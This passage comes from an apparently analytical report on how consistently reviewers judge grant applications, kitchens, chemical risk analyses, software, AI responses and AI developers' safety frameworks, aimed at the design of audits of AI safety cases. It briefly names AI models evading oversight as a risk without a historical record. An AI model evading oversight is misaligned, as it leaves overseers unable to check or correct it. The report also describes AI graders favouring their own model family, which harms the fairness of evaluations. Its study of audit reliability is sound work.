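Funders that routinely send each application to several reviewers produce the same kind of data without an experiment. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, so a funder would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.75. The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability of the four funders, despite having the smallest average disagreement between reviewers, because its scores were bunched together.

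Hesselberg and colleagues rescaled each grant reviewer's scores to remove differences in strictness, and disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular pairing of reviewer and application. Correcting for each auditor's strictness might therefore help little, although auditors from separate firms have less chance to learn shared norms than grant reviewers who work for the same funder for years.

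Contrary to what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted, reviewers whom a funder had chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than others. Experts may find more to disagree about, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed 6% less than ordinary panel members. These effects are not large, and the data are observational, but they do not support the idea that two better-qualified auditors would agree more.

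NIH reviewers score grant applications separately, then meet to discuss their differences and score again. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides, Carnes and Pier (2017) report Krippendorff's alpha for mock panels. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel and −0.05 between panels. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together, but agreement between panels was no better than chance. Cochrane's reviewers and Armijo-Olivo's panel similarly disagreed with each other about the risk of bias in clinical trials.

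Hesselberg and colleagues write that sending the same applications to independent panels would be the most direct test of panel decisions, but that this is usually too expensive. A developer with one safety case to review could afford it more easily than a funder with thousands of applications.

### Restaurant kitchens

Some disagreement among grant reviewers is natural because they have to predict how research will turn out, but food inspectors judge conditions they can see. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, ran a randomised trial with the food safety staff of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Half of the inspectors, chosen at random, took part in peer review, spending one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly selected colleague. Each pair visited premises together, took turns leading the inspection, and scored health code violations separately. They disagreed 60%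 of the time, despite observing identical conditions.

How serious this is depends on what counts as a disagreement. An inspection covers many rules, and two inspectors may differ on one while agreeing on the rest. In a hypothetical case where two inspectors gave the same answer 98% of the time on each of 45 rules, they would still differ on at least one rule in 60% of visits. Reviewers of a long safety case will likewise nearly always disagree about some step, so an audit should record how often a disagreement changes the verdict.

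After scoring, the inspectors discussed their differences. In weekly sessions, the department used the joint results to identify the rules that caused the most trouble and to write training material and guidance on them. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff from both groups had carried out independently. Peer review increased the violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17% to 19%, and appeared to reduce the variation between inspectors. The county has since made peer review standard practice.

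Ho assigned inspectors at random, so the change very probably came from the peer review and not from a difference between the groups. It also appeared in inspections that people did alone, so it was not just a matter of colleagues deferring to each other on the spot. The trial cannot show that all the extra violations were real, because nobody had a correct list for each kitchen. Peer review had two separate effects: it made the inspectors more alike and it made them stricter. If auditors of AI safety cases went through a similar peer review and started to find more faults, a developer could fairly ask whether its safety case had got worse or its auditors had become stricter.

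Discussion made the King County inspectors more consistent but did not reduce disagreement between the mock NIH panels. One likely reason is that the inspectors kept changing partners and their disagreements were used to write guidance for everyone, while each NIH panel settled its differences among its own members. If so, auditors from different organisations would gain more from swapping partners than from long discussion within one team.

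### Seven risk analyses of one ammonia plant

The closest industrial parallel to a safety case review is the European project ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the risk from the same ammonia storage plant. The teams came from experienced organisations, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO. They received the same documents, shared one site visit and saw the answers to one another's questions, but each used its own methods.

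The teams' lists of accident scenarios differed in detail, but every team identified the most important ones. The teams already used terms such as "likely event" and "catastrophic event" to mean different things, however, and Lauridsen and colleagues warn against using such labels carelessly among experts. AI developers rely on the same kind of label when they call a risk "low" or "very low".

Six teams estimated how often each of a common set of accidents would happen, and their numbers were much further apart. For the rupture of a 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was once in 2,500 years and the lowest was once in 50 million years. Much of the difference had mundane causes. The teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, from 10 metres to 900, and only some had allowed for the hours when the pipe was not in use. They also used different databases of past failures, or took different numbers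 from the same database.

To separate these causes from real differences in judgement, the project gave all the teams the same pipe length, operating hours and number of deliveries, and asked them to recalculate. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, before and after the recalculation.

| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
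| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Break between a ship and its unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Break between a truck and its unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a pressurised storage tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Common assumptions closed most of the gap for pipes but little or none of it elsewhere. For the truck's unloading arm, one team had broken the accident down into four causes: mechanical failure of the arm, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a faulty connection. Databases covered only the first, so the team had to guess the other three. Those guesses made up most of its total, which was hundreds of times higher than any other team's. This was the most detailed analysis of the accident, but the experiment cannot show whether it was also the most accurate.

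In Lauridsen and colleagues' own figures, the spread for the truck's tank grew from a factor of 150 to a factor of 3,100, because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold when it recalculated. They nevertheless describe the remaining spread as basically one to two powers of ten for everything except the truck's arm.

The six teams agreed much better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood, and all of them placed the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team did not estimate frequencies. It counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident, and ranked the truck's tank among the *most* likely to rupture because one or two failures would be enough. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the seventh team's method, which counts barriers without considering how strong each one is. A reviewer who is impressed that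 an AI developer has four layers of safeguards makes the same kind of judgement, and could easily disagree with one who tries to estimate how often each layer fails.

The teams also estimated how far a lethal cloud would spread. If a ship's tank ruptured in still weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill about 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The science was unsettled, and the teams' assumptions about how much spilled ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%. For the plant's refrigerated tank, the main problem was the wording of the question. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the entire contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke and the outer concrete wall held, and one assumed that part of the roof gave way. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty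 by importance and gave the definition of the scenario their highest mark.

These differences would have changed a planner's decision about where to allow homes. Keeping them out of the lethal zone around a ruptured pressurised tank would have required a distance of 570 metres on one team's figures and 3,800 metres on another's. Yet the teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population all judged it intolerable. Their estimates of how many people a once-in-100,000-years accident would affect ran from 20 to 2,000, while the Dutch limit that Lauridsen and colleagues used was 10. The project had invented a dense population near the plant, which raised the risk so far above the limit that the teams agreed despite a hundredfold difference in their estimates.

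The planner could not have told from the teams' stated uncertainty how far their estimates might differ. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated error range was significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. If the same is true of AI risk, a developer's or auditor's margin of error understates how far another competent team's estimate might differ from theirs.

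Unlike the ASSURANCE teams, reviewers of an AI safety case judge an existing argument rather than build their own. They start from the developer's definitions and assumptions, which should make them agree more. But the ammonia teams could look up how often pipes break, and no comparable record exists for AI models that evade oversight. Reviewers who try to put a number on that danger have to rely on guesses about causes that nobody has counted, as the team with the truck's arm did, and this should make them agree less.

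### Finding the flaws

Some reviewers differ before they score anything, because one notices a problem that another misses. Such problems include fallacies, which are errors of reasoning that can undermine a safety argument. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues classify them in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. An earlier report with the same title, by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, examined three industrial safety cases and concluded that fallacies were frequent and followed common themes.

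Recurring themes help anyone designing an appraisal instrument, since a checklist can name them. But a count of fallacies does not by itself show that two reviewers would mark the same ones. Reviewers may also disagree about whether a step, such as an argument by analogy, is fallacious at all. Repeating a review to find out is expensive. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, describes such reviews as manual, often labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise.

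Software design researchers have compared separate lists of flaws more thoroughly. In a usability evaluation, an evaluator looks for problems that a product will cause its users. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen's 2001 review, *The Evaluator Effect*, covers 11 studies in which several evaluators examined the same system with the same method. The average overlap between two evaluators' lists ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. If the evaluators were equally thorough and worked independently, each found between about a tenth and four-fifths of the problems, depending on the study.

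The effect appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. It also appeared with all three methods in the review: checking a design against rules of thumb, working through a task step by step, and watching users think aloud. Hertzum and Jacobsen blame vague goals and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. They do not think the effect can be eliminated, so they mainly advise using several evaluators.

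In an earlier experiment by Jacobsen, Hertzum and Bonnie John, four evaluators separately analysed the same four recordings of people using a program. Together they found 93 problems. All four caught 20% of them, and 46% were caught by only one evaluator, which by capture-recapture reasoning suggests that all four missed further problems. Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe problems from the full list, and no problem appeared in all four top tens.

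That last result matters most for safety cases. The evaluators disagreed about which problems were serious even when they had the complete list, so auditors who share their lists of flaws may still disagree about severity. Pooling several reviewers' lists is an easy way to find more flaws, but somebody still has to decide which of them are fatal, and agreement on that decision needs to be tested separately. The comparison has limits, because a usability problem is usually a small, concrete obstacle and evaluators can list dozens, while a safety case may depend on two or three assumptions that any competent reviewer would examine.

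### The same rater twice

Comparing reviewers with one another doesn't show how much of their disagreement comes from inconsistency within each person, who might judge the same case differently a week later. In Forscher's experiment, by far the largest source of variation was what remained after accounting for the proposal and the reviewer's general severity. To separate settled opinion from passing mood in that remainder, the same person would have to score the proposal again without remembering the first scoring.

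For *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), Messer, Brown and colleagues recruited 28 students with programming experience, most of whom had never graded before, and divided them into groups of four. The members of each group separately graded the same 40 programs for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation. All graders used the same rubric and a 14-step scale from F to A++. The researchers secretly repeated one program from the first batch in the second batch of 20. They told the graders that similar programs might appear, so that the repeat would not make them suspicious.

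Agreement between graders was poor. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.22 for correctness and 0.10 or less for the other three criteria. The weighted version of Gwet's coefficient averaged about 0.6 on the same grades, most of which were high. Even in the most consistent group, the four graders gave one program a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The program completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which appeared to do nothing. Two graders penalised the fault, and the other two gave more weight to the extra features the student had attempted.

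Messer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which thirty instructors graded two answers to a calculus problem, chosen to set sound reasoning against a correct result. Twelve graded one answer higher, thirteen graded the other higher, and five graded them equally. A reviewer of a safety case faces a similar choice when a developer's conclusion seems right but the argument for it is weak. Reviewers are likely to disagree in such cases unless their instructions specify whether to judge the conclusion or the argument.

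The hidden duplicate showed that individual graders were also inconsistent. Of the 22 who did not notice it, only one gave it the same four grades both times. A grader's two grades differed on average by 1.8 steps for correctness, 1.6 for documentation, 1.4 for readability and 1.3 for elegance. These averages include the six graders who did notice, at least one of whom made the two sets of grades match, so the true differences were probably somewhat larger. Yet 24 of the 28 told the interviewer that they had graded consistently, and 20 had rechecked their grades, though often only briefly.

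Two raters cannot reliably agree with each other more closely than each agrees with their own earlier grades. If a rater's grade for the same case moves by more than one step between readings, a one-step difference between two raters is no evidence that they hold different views.

The effect may be weaker among professional auditors. Messer and colleagues repeated only one program per group, and they deliberately chose one near the average grade, where graders were least consistent. Graders with more than a year's experience changed their grades less, but there were only four of them. Repeating a whole safety case without the reviewer noticing would also be difficult, since few people forget a document they spent weeks reading. Organisers could repeat individual claims instead. A reviewer who scores fifty claims over several weeks may not notice that one is a reworded repeat, and the two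 scores would show how consistent that reviewer is.

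## Experts and AI models judging AI safety material

Few experiments have asked qualified people to judge AI safety material independently of one another. The two closest to an audit, both from 2026, used short texts rather than safety cases. In one, psychiatrists rated AI models' replies to messages about mental health, and in the other, AI safety researchers compared research proposals.

### Psychiatrists rating AI responses

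In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four AI models had written to invented messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written which response. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The table gives the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha for each factor.

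| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

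All the single-rater figures are below 0.40, the usual cut-off for poor reliability. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel would need 8 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75 on active listening, 14 on severity of harm and 32 on boundaries.

Some of the low reliability figures for harm may reflect how similar the responses were. One psychiatrist's harm scores averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, so they could differ little between responses. Disagreement measured in scale points does not depend on this in the same way, and it was largest on some of the gravest topics. The mean absolute deviation between raters was 0.60 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those that risked punishing ADHD behaviour. Jafari and colleagues call this a high-stakes paradox. The gap is statistically significant but small, and responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations produced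 just as much disagreement as those about suicide.

### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

The psychiatrists' disagreement was systematic. Psychiatrist A scored higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, whereas random disagreement would make those shares about equal. The gap was widest on boundaries, the factor for how clearly a response conveys an AI model's limits. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while A gave 3s, 4s and 5s.

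A steady gap in strictness between raters explains the negative alpha on this factor better than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Two ratings of one response always come from different people, whereas some of the random pairs that alpha uses as its baseline come from the same person and contain no gap. Three raters who differed only in strictness would have an alpha of about −0.5. C's marks also hardly depended on A's. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A marked 4, but also to 92% of all responses. Correcting for C's strictness would therefore recover very little information about which responses are better, because C gave nearly all of them the same mark.

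In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists explained their scores. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and rated a response acceptable on boundaries if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail at that. C emphasised cultural context, and gave a high mark on boundaries only if the platform had "reminded the user that they were AI". All three positions are defensible in psychiatric practice.

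The interviews support the idea that principles caused much of the disagreement, but people who explain their scores afterwards may make them sound more principled than they were, and Jafari and colleagues had chosen the three raters for their different backgrounds. The harm scores are also ambiguous. Jafari and colleagues argue that C's low quality scores and high harm scores form one coherent outlook, because a high harm score means more danger. Elsewhere, they say every scale runs from 1 for worst to 5 for best, which would mean that C thought the responses were nearly harmless and that the scores don't form the outlook they describe. This second reading seems likelier, since under the first, C expected almost every response to do serious harm.

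Jafari and colleagues call the conflict over boundaries irreducible, which is partly right. A more specific rubric could have asked separately whether the response includes an explicit statement that it comes from an AI and whether it includes a referral to a professional. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on both questions, just as da Costa's physical therapy students agreed once they had written rules. Someone would still have had to decide whether a response without the AI statement is acceptable.

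This affects what an average score means. Suppose a response refers the user to a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI, so A gives it a 4 and C gives it a 2. The average is 3, which neither rater gave. Two raters like A and one like C would average 3.3, while two like C and one like A would average 2.7. If the pass mark is 3, the organiser decides the result by choosing the panel. A larger panel would only give a more precise estimate of how common each view is among the experts invited. That is useful for finding the profession's typical opinion, but an organiser who wants to know whether a system is safe enough learns more from seeing the split and the question that caused it.

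The psychiatrists' disagreement also varied with the AI model. They disagreed most on boundaries for GPT-5's responses and most on empathy for Grok-4's. In an audit of several developers, a reliability figure from one developer's safety documents might therefore not hold for another's.

### Researchers choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. Joren and Benton work at Anthropic, and Baig was in its fellowship programme. The proposals are more like safety cases than chatbot replies are, because each argues that a plan will achieve something and a reader has to judge whether it would.

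Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and assigned four to each question. Each researcher worked alone to score the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores.

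Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the same discussion. Random choices would match half the time. The table shows how often preferences matched for proposals on the same question, excluding ties.

| First researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
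|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement between separate pairs overall, just as it did not between separate NIH grant panels. Agreement rose only where the first researcher was strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and these cases made up about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. That rise could be partly due to chance, because each figure is based on 70 comparisons or fewer. Averaging two partners' original scores did not raise agreement either (57%).

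For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, whose labels matched the other researchers' scores 77% of the time, excluding seven ties. When the two proposals answered different questions, the comparison scores could come from two different people, which Baig and colleagues think makes the estimate slightly too low.

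Other features of the test probably make the match rate too high. Baig and colleagues chose the filters by checking which ones raised agreement in the same data. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way if the 85 pairs were independent, but it is wider because four proposals appear ten times each. Without those four, 52 pairs remain and the match rate falls to about 70%. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures how much others share that person's taste.

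A 77% match is about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. If one proposal in each pair is truly better and two equally accurate researchers make independent mistakes, a 77% match means each is right about 87% of the time. By the same reasoning, the 53% match before filtering means each is right only about 62% of the time. An auditor cannot judge only the clear cases, so the lower figure may be the better guide to a first reading of a safety argument.

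Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Auditors could resolve these by showing each other the passage or the paper. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, caused 23%. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A panel could discuss such differences at length and still disagree, as the psychiatrists might.

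The researchers also worked quickly. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the LessWrong forum estimated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, which fits the schedule of two and a half hours for fifteen proposals. More time would probably reduce the misreadings, but it might not change how much a researcher values novelty.

### Could AI models replace human raters?

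AI raters are cheap and could read a whole risk report as many times as an auditor wanted. On TASTE, however, 19 models matched the labels between 41% and 60% of the time, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring highest. Its result could be luck, because with 92 pairs a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to reach about 60%. There is some evidence against this, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

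The answer key for TASTE is a set of opinions, so a low score does not prove that a model has poor judgement. Even a model that always picked the better proposal would match labels that are 87% accurate only 87% of the time. Models do better on research tasks that have a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had AI models design experiments on eight open-ended problems, while a separate AI agent did the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power of the best human attempts to reach the same score. A safety argument about a catastrophe that has not happened has no such score, so an AI rater's verdict on it is as hard to check as a human's.

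Consistency is easy to measure in AI raters because, unlike the student graders, a model can receive the same question in a fresh session with no memory of the first. When Baig and colleagues did this, Claude Opus 5's stated probability that one proposal was better moved by only about 5 percentage points on average. Yet its choices matched the expert preference labels 51% of the time, no better than chance. Averaging a hundred of the model's answers would remove most of the remaining variation, but not any error the answers share.

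Different models can share errors too. The instructions told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still did when both proposals addressed the same question. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models by 17 points, although this check used only 18 pairs. Several models also changed their answers when the proposals swapped places, in one case by 25 points on average. AI raters from different companies could agree because they share a habit like focusing on the question, and an auditor would see high reliability.

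### Checking AI graders against people

Researchers who use AI models as graders have developed ways to test them against people, mostly on tasks where the experts' grades are easier to trust. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists known biases in AI graders, including favouring models from the same family and preferring longer answers. Both could affect the result if an auditor asked Claude to assess Anthropic's risk report.

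The institute proposes a statistical model that estimates the effect of the grader alongside whatever the researchers wanted to measure. It predicts each grade from a weighted sum of factors, one of which can be whether a human or an AI gave it. As an invented example, suppose that people and an AI model judge the same 40 claims from safety cases, and people accept 24 while the AI accepts 32. The odds of acceptance are 1.5 to 1 for people and 4 to 1 for the AI, so the AI's odds are about 2.7 times as high. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values with their probabilities. Here, treating the two sets of verdicts as separate samples gives a range from about 1, meaning the AI is no more lenient than people, to about 7. That range is too wide to tell, from 40 claims, whether the AI needs correcting.

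Even a precise estimate of average leniency would not show whether the AI accepts the same claims as people do. An AI and a person could each accept 24 of 40 claims and have only 8 in common. Researchers can add factors to the statistical model, such as the length of the argument, to find where the AI and people disagree. They would need several people to grade each claim, because an AI that differed from a single harsh expert would look biased.

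An AI grader's agreement with experts also depends on how the auditor instructs it. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods on essays, biology tasks and attempts to make models produce harmful content. Giving the AI a single rubric worked best, reducing its average error against expert grades by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with existing AI graders. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria did worse, although this seems to help human raters. In a small pilot, the single-rubric grader matched or beat non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues still advise test builders to validate the AI against experts in the field first.

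That check is feasible for the factual parts of an audit. Experts can establish whether a risk report states how many people tested a safeguard, then count how often the AI finds the right answer. An AI reader might also catch some of the misreadings behind 17% of the researchers' disagreements by pointing each reviewer to the relevant passage, though Baig and colleagues did not test this. AI agents already gather evidence for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of AI developers. An AI's judgment of whether the stated testing was enough to rule out a catastrophe is harder to validate, because the experts would first have to agree on the answer.

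## Published scorecards of AI developers' safety documents

Several organisations score AI developers' published documents against a fixed list of criteria and rank the companies by the results. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is led by Stanford, two researchers separately answer yes-or-no questions, and AI agents now gather some of the evidence. At SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, one researcher proposes each score and colleagues check it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, averages letter grades from a panel of academics and advocates. Zach Stein-Perlman writes AI Lab Watch alone. Of these four scorecards, only the Transparency Index publishes how often its raters agreed.

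### Two raters and a hundred yes-or-no questions

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored ten companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator a company met. The indicators concern what companies disclose, such as the size of their models, the wages of their data labelers, and the results of their risk evaluations. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,000 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 85.2%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. Most disagreements arose because one researcher had overlooked something or the two had interpreted the details of an indicator differently.

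The next two editions, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), report percentage agreement but not kappa. A reader can estimate kappa by assuming that both researchers awarded points at the same rate, equal to the average company's score. In 2024 the average was 58 out of 100, so chance agreement would be 0.58² + 0.42², or 0.51, and kappa would be about 0.70. The same method gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the published 0.67.

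| Edition | Companies | Splits between raters | Agreement | Average final score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 148 of 1,000 | 85.2% | 37 | 0.67 (published) |
| 2024 | 14 | 206 of 1,400 | 85.3% | 58 | about 0.70 (estimated) |
| 2025 | 13 | 138 of 1,300 | 89.4% | 41 | 0.75 to 0.78 (estimated) |

The 2025 kappa estimate is a range because the published average of 41 differs from the two raters' original average. The average rose by 9.7 points after companies replied to their draft scores, so the original was probably nearer 31. An average of 31 puts chance agreement at 0.57 and kappa at 0.75, while an average of 41 gives a kappa of 0.78. The correction hardly matters for 2024, because any original average between 42 and 58 gives a kappa of about 0.70.

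Between 2023 and 2024, the researchers switched from searching the web for evidence themselves to having each company submit a report addressing every indicator, partly so that they would miss less and have less to interpret. Agreement stayed at 85%. Some of the companies were different in the second year, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that overlooked information had not been the main cause of disagreement.

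Agreement rose in 2025, after the researchers rewrote most of the indicators. Previously, companies could earn a point for any clear description of what their model could do, even an incomplete one. Under the new wording, they had to list the capabilities they had specifically optimised the model for. To earn a point for a reproducible evaluation, they had to publish the code and prompts. Tighter definitions like these are a likely reason for the improvement, but other causes are possible because only nine indicators stayed the same and four of the companies were not in the 2024 edition.

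A company's total score is more reliable than its score on any single indicator. In 2023 the two raters disagreed on about 15 indicators per company. If each disagreement was equally likely to favour either rater, their totals for a company would typically differ by about 4 points (the square root of 15). The standard deviation of the companies' scores was 14, so one rater's total would have a reliability of about 0.96. This estimate fails if one rater was consistently stricter, because the disagreements would then add up instead of cancelling. Even a reliability of 0.96 is not enough to rank companies with nearly equal scores, such as OpenAI and Stability AI, which finished one point apart in 2023, with OpenAI ahead.

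The raters can also agree on a wrong answer because they work from the same file. For six companies that sent no report in 2025, the team compiled one itself and had an AI agent search separately. On average, the agent found more relevant information on 13 indicators per company, and the team found more on 8. Wan and colleagues combined the results. If both searches had missed a disclosure, both raters would have given a zero, and the agreement figure would have gone up.

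### Rebuttals by companies

The raters score independently, discuss every disagreement until they reach consensus, and then send the company its scores and their reasons. In 2023, eight of the ten companies contested some scores, nearly nine each on average, and gained an average of 1.25 points. Bommasani and colleagues left most contested scores unchanged, but the complaints often revealed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, so the researchers clarified their definitions.

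By 2025 this stage had become much more important. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, often over many emails and meetings. They gained 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The average gain was almost as large as the 10.6 indicators per company on which the raters had split. The agreement figure therefore applies to scores that differ quite a lot from the published ones.

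Letting companies reply is sensible because they know best where they have disclosed something, and some replies contain new disclosures, which the index is meant to encourage. But a company has little reason to challenge a point it did not deserve. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. An auditor who lets a developer respond to a draft could publish the scores from before and after the response to show how much it changed them.

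All the raters belonged to the team that ran the index, and people who have worked together on definitions may agree more often than strangers would. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future editions might use outside scorers. That would be much closer to the situation of a developer choosing between two audit firms.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

Judging the quality of a company's safety framework is harder than checking whether the company discloses the size of its model. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), proposed seven criteria, such as robustness, that graders would mark from A to F. The paper suggested three ways to use the rubric. A survey or a Delphi study would have measured agreement between graders, since both collect separate grades of the same framework, but an audit could rely on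 a single opinion. The paper did not grade any company, and the scorecards that did used different methods.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports SaferAI's scores for 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained.

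This procedure cannot produce a reliability figure, because each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion got only one initial score, which the reviewers saw before forming an opinion. The number of scores they changed would reflect both how much they disagreed and how much the first scorer influenced them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might differ and that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. Those levels are 25 points apart, one of the largest steps on the scale, compared with 10 points at either end.

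Dividing the work by dimension can also distort comparisons between dimensions. If the governance researcher tended to score 10 points higher than the other would have, every company's governance score would be 10 points too high and its overall score 2.5 points too high. The ranking would not change, since the same person scored all 12 companies on governance, but governance would look stronger relative to the other dimensions. Stelling and colleagues compare dimensions by calculating a "peer ceiling" from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. It is 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banking and aviation, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

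That is plausible, but a more generous governance scorer would also raise the ceiling. There is no sign of this in the medians, which are 20% for governance and 16, 17 and 21% for the other dimensions. Still, companies might be weaker on governance, with a lenient scorer hiding it. To settle the question, each initial scorer could have scored a random sample of the other's criteria without seeing the existing scores. Peer ceilings are also biased upward, because the highest of 12 scores is more likely than the others to contain an error in the company's favour, and the ceiling comes from picking the highest score 65 times.

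Comparing the scores with an earlier set from SaferAI gives a rough check on how stable they are. The Future of Life Institute published the earlier set in July 2025, in *Risk Identification*, *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* and *Risk Governance*. The table leaves out Google DeepMind and xAI because they changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working.

| Dimension | Anthropic, July 2025 | Anthropic, later paper | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, later paper | Meta, July 2025 | Meta, later paper |
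|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 28% | 26% | 27% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 26% | 21% | 34% | 28% | 36% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 48% | 49% | 38% | 35% | 15% | 15% |

Meta fell from first of the three companies to last on risk identification. Much of the drop came from its score for risk modelling, meaning how it works out the ways a model could lead to harm, which fell from 69% to 41%. All three companies scored lower on risk analysis, which looks more like a change in the criteria or in how strictly someone applied them than three separate corrections. The July list had 66 criteria, so the two lists differ slightly, but the table does not show how much of the change in scores this explains. Governance scores moved by 3 points at most, perhaps because the governance scorer was more consistent, or because it is easier to check whether a company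 has a risk committee than whether its risk modelling is precise.

Changes of this size are far larger than some of the gaps in the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the July list, one criterion, whether a company publishes risk models for all its risk areas, carried 4% of the total weight. Raising Google DeepMind's score on it by one step, from 50% to 75%, would add one point to its overall score and tie it with Meta.

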